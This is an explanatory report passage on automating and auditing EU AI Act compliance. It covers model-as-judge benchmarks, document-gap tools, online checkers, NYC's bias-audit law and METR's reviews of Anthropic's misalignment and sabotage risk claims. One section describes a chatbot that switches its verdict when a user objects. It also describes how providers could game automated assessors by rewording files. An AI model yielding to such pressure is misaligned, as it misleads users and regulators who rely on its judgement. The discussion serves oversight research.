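Providing the text of the law made a bigger difference. When GPT-4o received only the article number and had to rely on what it had learned in training, its kappa dropped to 0.654. This is a good reason to give any model used for this work the current text of the articles. Two models with special legal training, Saul-7B and Saul-54B, scored only 0.183 and 0.596. Both are fairly small, so their results are weak evidence of what legal training would do for a larger model.

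### What a high kappa means

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863 measures its agreement with the experts' median score, which may itself be wrong about the law. On the credit-scoring excerpt, which the experts scored 1, 5 and 5, a model that answered 5 would match the median even if a court later agreed with the expert who gave the 1.

The model's kappa of 0.863 measures its agreement with the experts' median score, while the experts' alpha of 0.651 measures their agreement with one another. Every unusual score lowers alpha, but the median filters most of them out. A model that matched the median every time would have a kappa of 1, and the experts' alpha would still be 0.651. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that the model agrees with the experts better than they agree with one another.

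Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using 60 excerpts and three experts. For each expert, they checked whether a model's scores were closer than that expert's to the scores of the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test for all three experts, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two. The other seven models passed for none, including GPT-4o, despite its fairly high kappa of 0.775. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore stand in for one of these experts on this task, which was to read a single candid excerpt without questioning the provider.

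Using a second model to check the first may not help much. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other (kappa 0.92) much more than either agreed with the experts, and both scored 42.5% of the excerpts too high. A firm could therefore mistake shared leniency for confirmation that the scores were right.

### Tests of newer models

Current models would probably do better on AIReg-Bench, but the tests of newer models cover narrower tasks. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* reports on a competition held between May and August 2026, with 110 questions about the AI Act. Five assistants built for regulatory work competed against three general-purpose systems, two of which were based on GPT-5.5. For each question, experts had written up to five points that a correct answer must contain, and another model checked the answers for those points.

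One of the harder questions concerns a contractor that runs a region's gas supply. The contractor licenses an AI system, retrains it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. A good answer identifies the rules for deciding whether the system is high-risk and whether the contractor has become its provider. In a harder version of the test, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain invented material, and only the assistant's reply to that objection counted.

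Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems. The result may overstate how well specialised products perform, because the organisers contacted about 50 companies, laboratories and individuals and only five agreed to take part. A firm choosing a compliance assistant should therefore compare it with an ordinary chatbot that can search the web. The questions supplied all the facts that an assessor would have to establish.

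*EADC* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models' answers comply with legal rules, also uses a model as judge. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.79 for agreement between that model and a legal expert on 36 answers. The benchmark lists what each answer must and must not contain, so the judge's task is much narrower than deciding whether data are "sufficiently representative".

### Finding gaps in technical documentation

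Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, used software for the more modest job of finding information missing from a technical file. They turned Annex IV and the articles it refers to into 65 yes/no questions, such as whether the file contains installation instructions. They wrote documentation for two high-risk systems, one that approves credit and one that estimates medical expenses, based on open-source tutorials from IBM.

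They compared two approaches. In the first, ChatGPT read the file and rated how well it answered each question. The second used a tool called DoXpert, which works in several steps:

1. It splits the file into paragraphs and selects those closest in meaning to the question.
2. It passes only these paragraphs to GPT-4.
3. GPT-4 answers the question and cites the paragraphs it used, or replies that it cannot answer.
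4. DoXpert scores how relevant and how detailed the explanation is.

About half the required information was missing from the first drafts. DoXpert's answers matched the researchers' record of the gaps on 82% of the questions for one system and 83% for the other. ChatGPT's answers matched on about 70% with GPT-4 and about 50% with GPT-3.5, which marked almost nothing as missing. In one case, GPT-3.5 rated the file as answering the question about installation instructions well, then contradicted this by noting that the file did not explicitly mention any.

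The researchers used DoXpert's answers to fill the gaps, which roughly doubled the length of both files. Three legal experts then answered the same 65 questions for each file, and the majority view served as the correct answer. They found that the files satisfied 114 of the 130 questions and failed the other 16. The rates that Sovrano and colleagues published imply these totals for the two files together:

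| Method | Answers matching the experts (of 130) | Gaps found (of 16) | False alarms (of 114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 114 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 113 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 66 | 10 | 58 |
| DoXpert | 118 | 5 | 1 |

DoXpert matched the experts' judgments 118 times, only four more than a tool that always answered yes would have. It missed 11 of the 16 gaps, partly because the researchers had already fixed the ones it could detect, so most of those left were ones it couldn't. But a firm would use the tool in the same way, and could still hand its lawyers a file with a dozen gaps. GPT-4 on its own found twice as many gaps, but it also reported 58 that the experts didn't see.

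Some of DoXpert's mistakes concerned important facts. In the medical file, it treated general fairness measures as accuracy figures for particular groups of people. In the CV firm's file, the same mistake could hide that nobody had measured the error rate for applicants over 50.

The versions of ChatGPT dated from June 2023, and current models would probably make fewer such errors. But the questions are mainly about whether information is present, which is easier to judge than whether it is good enough. The experts still disagreed on 22% of the questions for one system and 32% for the other, mostly about how much detail was sufficient. DoXpert's scores for relevance and detail tended to be lower on those questions, so an assessor could use low scores to decide where to read more closely.

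*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) goes further in breaking rules into small questions. It uses a model to translate regulations into checklists and decision trees that a computer can run. For each item, the model then considers the facts of the case and what would follow if they were different. The researchers report more accurate assessments with better evidence, but they tested the method on privacy and data protection cases, not on the AI Act.

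### Online compliance checkers

Many firms will first encounter automated assessment on a website where they answer questions about their system and learn which rules apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examines 12 checkers, including one from the European Commission. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analyse technical material. One checker run by a non-profit had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

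The researchers wrote six scenarios, each meant to lead to a different result under the Act:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work (prohibited)
- a provider of CV-screening software (high-risk)
- a shop with a customer service chatbot (transparency duties)
- a provider of a general-purpose model (the rules for such models)
- a company that uses a spam filter (minimal risk)
- a model built only for research (outside the Act).

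They entered all six into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. Every questionnaire gave a risk level and a list of obligations, but only four established the user's role, and without it the list can be misleading. If the CV firm received a deployer's obligations, it might not learn that it has to complete a conformity assessment. An employer that received a provider's obligations might start writing an Annex IV file for software it had only bought.

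Coverage of the Act was uneven as well:

| Subject | Tools that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | 10 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 9 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, instructions, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14) | 5 each |
| Logging; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 12 and 15) | 4 each |
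| Fundamental rights impact assessment, registration (Articles 27 and 49) | 3 each |

Most of the tools therefore stop before the conformity assessment. That is reasonable for a tool meant only to classify a system, provided the user knows that the assessment still has to be done.

The advice was often vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word or phrase expressing uncertainty or a condition, such as "may" or "if". Some caution is justified, because a questionnaire can't capture everything about a system. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should state its current conclusion, the missing fact, and how the conclusion would change once the user supplies that fact.

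They also looked at 220 sentences with words such as "must" and "should", and 168 of them did not tell the user what to do. Most of the 168 stated a legal duty, such as the need to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50. A similar sentence about Article 10 would tell the CV firm that it has duties concerning data, but not that it should compare its applications with the people likely to apply in Poland.

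Some tools gave wrong results. One questionnaire classed any system for real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only certain uses by law enforcement in public places. The provider of a lawful system had to give a false answer to continue. A chatbot wrongly classed the same system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classed it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

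Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may give users a false sense of compliance. They did not check every report for legal correctness, and they selected the tools in September 2025, so some may have improved since. Their conclusion is still sound, because even a perfect questionnaire would rely only on the user's description.

### Documents written to please the software

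Providers want to pass their assessments, and software makes it easy to keep trying. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good result from a language model. According to Tao and colleagues, users could leave out facts, choose ambiguous wording or argue with a chatbot until they get a more favourable answer. In one of their conversations, a chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a chatbot that changes its answer so easily might also do so when the user is wrong.

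A provider can defeat a fairly accurate tool by rewording a defective file and resubmitting it. Suppose a model wrongly passes such a file 10% of the time, and each new wording has an independent chance of passing. If the provider submits ten versions, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, but the provider could also improve its chances by learning from the model's explanations.

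An honest provider can end up doing something similar. The IBM tutorials did not cover human oversight, so Sovrano and colleagues added paragraphs to the credit file describing several layers of it, and DoXpert then marked the question as answered. This was harmless in a research exercise, but a provider could add similar paragraphs about oversight that doesn't exist, and software that reads only the file couldn't detect this. For user instructions, DoXpert accepted a link to another document. Two of the three experts considered the instructions in the medical file missing or insufficient.

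AIReg-Bench cannot show how well models resist this, because its excerpts describe their systems' defects openly. Researchers could test it by removing the mention of the wealthy districts from the SafeRoute excerpt, without changing the fictional system, and measuring how much the models' scores rise. Meanwhile, an assessor who receives a favourable automated result should ask how many versions of the file the provider tried and what changed between them. If the error rates improved between versions, there should be a new test to explain the improvement.

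### What notified bodies say about their own use of AI

Notified bodies for medical devices already use AI. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports on a panel in Lisbon in May 2026, where Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD described an internal system trained on data that manufacturers had volunteered. He said it was most valuable for simple tasks: checking that a file is complete, comparing blocks of text for consistency, recognising references to standards and searching. Another notified body, GMED, has been more cautious. It built an online portal for applications first and is still working out where to add AI and how to protect manufacturers' data.

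Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who moderated the panel, said the rules for notified bodies depend on the qualifications of people, not models, so qualified staff have to approve every finding. Fischer added that they should base decisions on the documentation itself, not an AI summary of it. When someone asked who would be liable if a manufacturer's AI introduced an error that the notified body missed, Vollebregt replied that responsibility lay with the person who decided what went into the submission.

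A year earlier, regulators and notified bodies on a similar panel said that AI was still prone to errors and needed human review, according to Al-Faruque's *Euro Convergence* (2025). Neither report gives error rates, and a notified body has an interest in saying that its experts remain in charge. Vollebregt has noticed that some auditors' questions have suddenly become more polished and more numerous, which he takes as a sign that the auditors are using AI. TÜV SÜD is considering connecting its AI directly to a manufacturer's. If one model wrote the file and another checked it, weaknesses that both models share could go unnoticed.

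### Which tasks to hand over

The best tasks to give to software are those whose results a person can check quickly. If a tool marks paragraph 12 as containing the installation instructions, the assessor can read that paragraph. But to confirm a score of 4 out of 5 for the CV firm's data, the assessor would have to repeat the assessment.

| Task | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Finding the passages that answer each question | Hand over, if the tool cites them |
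| Comparing versions, references and figures within the file | Hand over, and have a person look at each discrepancy |
| Listing missing information | Use as a first pass, because DoXpert missed 11 of the 16 gaps |
| Determining the risk class and the user's role | Use for orientation, then check against the Act |
| Scoring compliance with an article | Use as a second opinion, after the assessor has recorded a score |
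| Deciding whether a bias, a warning or a remaining risk is acceptable | Keep with a person |

The order matters in the fifth row, since an assessor who sees the model's score first may drift towards it.

The last row would stay the same even if models became much better at predicting experts' scores, because when the law leaves a question open, someone has to choose an answer and defend it to an authority.

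The studies tested software on documents and questionnaires, so they don't show how well an AI agent would do the large task of comparing a file with the code, the logs and the staff's own accounts. Part of that task looks easy to automate. For example, an agent with access to the CV firm's commit records could probably find the error about the graduation dates, but the assessor would still have to make sure the agent had received the complete records.

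Automated reading may also save less time than it appears to. In the study by Sovrano and colleagues, experts took about 90 minutes on average to answer all 65 questions for a roughly 20-page file. A real Annex IV file would take longer, but still far less time than correcting a serious gap in the data.

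## Who should carry out an assessment, and how should an audit be designed?

The AI Act lets most providers of Annex III systems use their own staff for the judgements that need a person. Providers can also hire an outside assessor, and lawmakers could one day require them to.

### The arguments about self-assessment

A provider's own staff know the system best. At the CV firm, a data engineer can explain in ten minutes why the team dropped a field from the training data. An outsider first has to sign a confidentiality agreement and find the right records. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed often got no access to the model.

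Self-assessment is also cheaper, and it doesn't depend on a supply of qualified outsiders. The EU considered that supply when it limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase", because existing certifiers were experienced in product safety and AI poses different risks (Recital 125 of the Act).

The main argument against self-assessment is the conflict of interest. If the assessor fails the CV tool, colleagues miss a launch and the employer loses sales, which can make an assessor lenient even if nobody asks them to be. The provider also decides how much to examine, so it can leave out a group of applicants or a way of using the tool that might cause problems. Nobody outside the firm will notice the leniency or the omissions unless an authority asks for the file.

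Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), Mökander, Axente and colleagues examined the draft Act and wanted to keep internal assessment, but with stronger safeguards and verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards, with disclosure of the main findings and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits.

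Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the provider signs a declaration and risks a large fine if it is false. The threat of a fine works only if authorities check enough firms, and check them well. Defenders can also reply that an outside auditor has a conflict of interest too, because the client chooses and pays the auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) supports the second reply with a two-year trial involving industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors were much less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants then reduced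 their pollution.

Hiring an outside assessor doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the provider can choose a lenient one. The Gujarat remedy would be harder to apply to AI because two honest assessors can disagree about whether data are "sufficiently representative", whereas a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools every year. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

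Under Local Law 144, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the disparate impact metric listed in capAI, with the group selected most often as the comparison. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is, as a rule of thumb, a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

It also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that treats older applicants badly could still get good audit results, because nobody has to calculate a ratio for age.

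Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. After the researchers had checked the students' findings and contacted employers, the count was:

| Published by the employer | Employers (of 391) | Share |
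|---|---|---|
| Audit report | 18 | 5% |
| Notice to applicants | 13 | 3% |
| Both | 11 | 3% |

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and 124 of the 391 had no job openings in the city at the time. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it didn't. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that said its recruiters treated a CV tool's score as a minor factor would therefore need no audit, even if another employer using the same tool did.

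Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. The AI Act reduces this problem by basing the high-risk class mainly on a system's intended use, and by making providers who claim an exception under Article 6(3) register anyway. The problem remains when a provider wrongly believes its product falls outside Annex III altogether, because that provider will not appear in the database.

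The published results look very good. The 18 reports included 13 distinct ones, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. For *Auditing Work* (2024), a study led from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. But according to Wright and colleagues, auditors in those interviews said that many, if not most, of the tools on sale fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

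Selective publication could account for the gap. Suppose 200 employers audit their tools and half get a bad result. If 40% of those with good results publish them, but only 2% of those with bad results do, the public sees 40 good audits and two bad ones. An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing a bad result, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win far more in a discrimination case. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

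The reports also often leave out small groups. An auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants. It is reasonable to worry that small samples give unreliable ratios, as with the CV firm's 30 suitable Polish applicants. But "too few to tell" is still a finding, and reporting it at least warns readers that nobody knows how the tool treats those people.

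Groves and colleagues found that the auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors who build the tools, and that people in the industry disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law helps little, because it puts the duty on the employer while the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also doesn't specify how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence to collect beyond the required figures, or how to interpret that evidence. An employer may exclude some periods from the data, as long as it discloses this.

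Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report problems with how reliable the data is and which groups the audits include. They work for Eticas, which sells audit software, so they benefit if lawmakers ask for more thorough testing, but their complaints match those of the auditors who talked to Groves and colleagues.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. His team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A note by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective"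 and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. He made 13 recommendations. The department has promised to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 17 are potential violations, and some employers may have a good defence, but borderline cases are unlikely to explain a difference of 17 to one. This difference weakens the argument that the threat of a fine keeps companies honest when they assess themselves, because the threat depends on an authority that notices violations. European authorities will have one advantage over New York's because they can demand the Annex IV file, but they will need staff who can read it critically.

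The law may have had benefits that don't appear in the audits. Wright and colleagues think its best effect could be to make employers pause to measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

Local Law 144 gives auditors an exact formula for a narrow question, while outside reviewers of the most capable AI models have to answer a very broad question without one. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that conflict with what people intended. It based this on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Like a notified body, the reviewers had to examine a file that the developer had written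 to support its own conclusion, although they were not assessing it against the AI Act.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

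METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but the reason it is low matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but if it is low because the models are not capable enough, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the private version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version still changed their view on one point, because they made the reviewers think its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

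METR had much more information for its next review, which examined whether AI could speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain about the speed-up from AI in its private report than in its public one. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have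 been more informative. Both descriptions are accurate, and an outsider would have needed the private figures to choose between them.

METR had less evidence when it tested a product from outside. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but these could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

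Greater access came with limits on publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing the redactions is better than hiding them, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of figures they can't see.

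In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. SE Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not independent enough. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with a comparable personal connection to a client might have to withdraw. SE Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

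METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report from February, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Reviewers who wanted only to please the company would be unlikely to publish that. But outsiders can't tell whether closer ties softened other findings, and Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access. Preventing that would take a fixed-term contract or a law.

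In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that more people can work out what the standards should be. The same reasoning applies to the AI Act while most of its harmonised standards are missing, because nobody else can learn from an assessor's interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy if it stays in a confidential file.

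### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A firm that wants an outside opinion without letting outsiders inspect its product can have how it manages AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard requires the firm to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct problems. The firm must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in an annex to the standard.

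The certifier checks that these arrangements exist and that people follow them. It examines only a sample of the work, which may not include the product a customer cares about. The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so the CV firm could have only its Berlin office certified even if a team in Warsaw built the tool.

Even if the certificate covers the right team, it doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio. Suppose the certifier finds that the CV firm tested its tool, discovered that it rejects older applicants twice as often, recorded the result and scheduled a fix for next quarter. The management system could be working well, but an employer still wouldn't know whether to buy the current version. The employer should ask for the certificate's scope and, separately, for test results on the version for sale.

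ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It specifies what an audit team must know about AI and how the certifier should calculate the time an audit needs. The general standard also requires certifiers to stay impartial and bars them from selling clients advice on the management system they are going to certify. In the Canadian certification pilot, EY both advised ATB on its management system and acted as its certifier.

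These rules address some of the doubts in New York about who is a legitimate auditor. They don't solve the payment problem, because the client still chooses and pays the certifier. A team that meets ISO/IEC 42006 is qualified to judge how a company manages AI, but this takes different skills from rerunning a bias test.

### The supply of notified bodies

Under the AI Act, a body that wants to assess high-risk systems applies to the notifying authority in its country, which checks its competence, independence and resources. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. The Commission publishes the list of designated bodies and what each may assess.

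Article 31 of the Act sets stricter conditions than Local Law 144 or METR's agreement with Anthropic. A notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design the system or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. The provider still pays the fee and can choose among the bodies.

The number of notified bodies on the Commission's list doesn't affect the CV firm. The provider of a face recognition system may need a notified body while standards are missing, so it should check the list before setting a launch date. A designation for medical devices or machinery doesn't by itself qualify a body to assess biometrics.

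Extending outside assessment to every Annex III system would require many more assessors. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and critics still consider METR understaffed for a single developer. A CV tool is much simpler than a frontier model, but many more firms sell CV tools. A shortage of assessors could lead to long queues or hurried assessments. Lawmakers could start by having outsiders assess a random sample of self-assessed systems, which would need fewer assessors and still give every provider a reason to keep an honest file.

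### What an audit has to settle

**Scope** should be based on the system's purpose, as Wright and colleagues recommend. New York let employers decide whether a tool influenced their decisions enough to be covered, and almost all of those who replied decided that it didn't. For the CV tool, the terms of the audit should name the version, the countries where employers will use it and the groups of applicants for whom it will be tested. Those groups should include older people, disabled people and people who apply in Polish, whether or not the provider expects good results for them.

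**Access** must include material that the provider would rather keep private, because that is where METR found the weaker monitoring and the estimate close to 2. The assessor of the CV tool needs the commit records, the training and test data, and a way to run the version being sold. If an employer commissions the audit, its contract with the vendor must give the auditor this access, or the auditor will be in the same position as many in New York. The report should list every request that the provider refused.

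**Independence** depends on who chooses the assessor, who pays and who can end the work. The Gujarat trial changed several of these at once, so it doesn't show which matters most. A regulator could copy the whole arrangement, but the CV firm can do less on its own. It can pick someone outside the product team, have that person report to the board, and agree not to stop the audit because of a bad result. If it hires an assessor from outside the firm, it can also agree a fixed fee in advance.

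**The evidence** should come from more than one kind of source. An auditor cannot tell from an impact ratio why a tool selects fewer women, and METR could not tell from its 38 tasks how much further the model's abilities went. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. An audit of the CV tool might start with error rates for each group, then use the training data and interviews with recruiters to look for the cause of any difference.

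An audit report should include any **dissent** among the assessors. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. According to Brinsa, most, but not all, of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Reporting that split is useful because a single agreed figure would have overstated their certainty. Assessors of the CV tool could each record a score and a reason before they confer, then report any remaining disagreement along with the provider's reply.

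Decisions about **publication** should be made before anyone knows the result. In New York, employers could see their ratios first, then weigh the fine for not publishing against the risk of a lawsuit if they did. A common format and a central register would make a missing report easier to notice. Personal data and details that would help an attacker can legitimately be kept secret, and METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss is a good model for handling this. The CV firm could publish its error rates and the number of people tested in each group without revealing how the model works.

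Reassessment should follow changes to the system as well as a fixed schedule. METR's November review covered the models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. New York requires a new audit every year, but an employer could start giving the tool's score much more weight within a week of the audit. For the CV tool, the firm could agree to a new assessment whenever it retrains the model, enters another country or learns that recruiters have stopped reading the applications at the bottom of the list.
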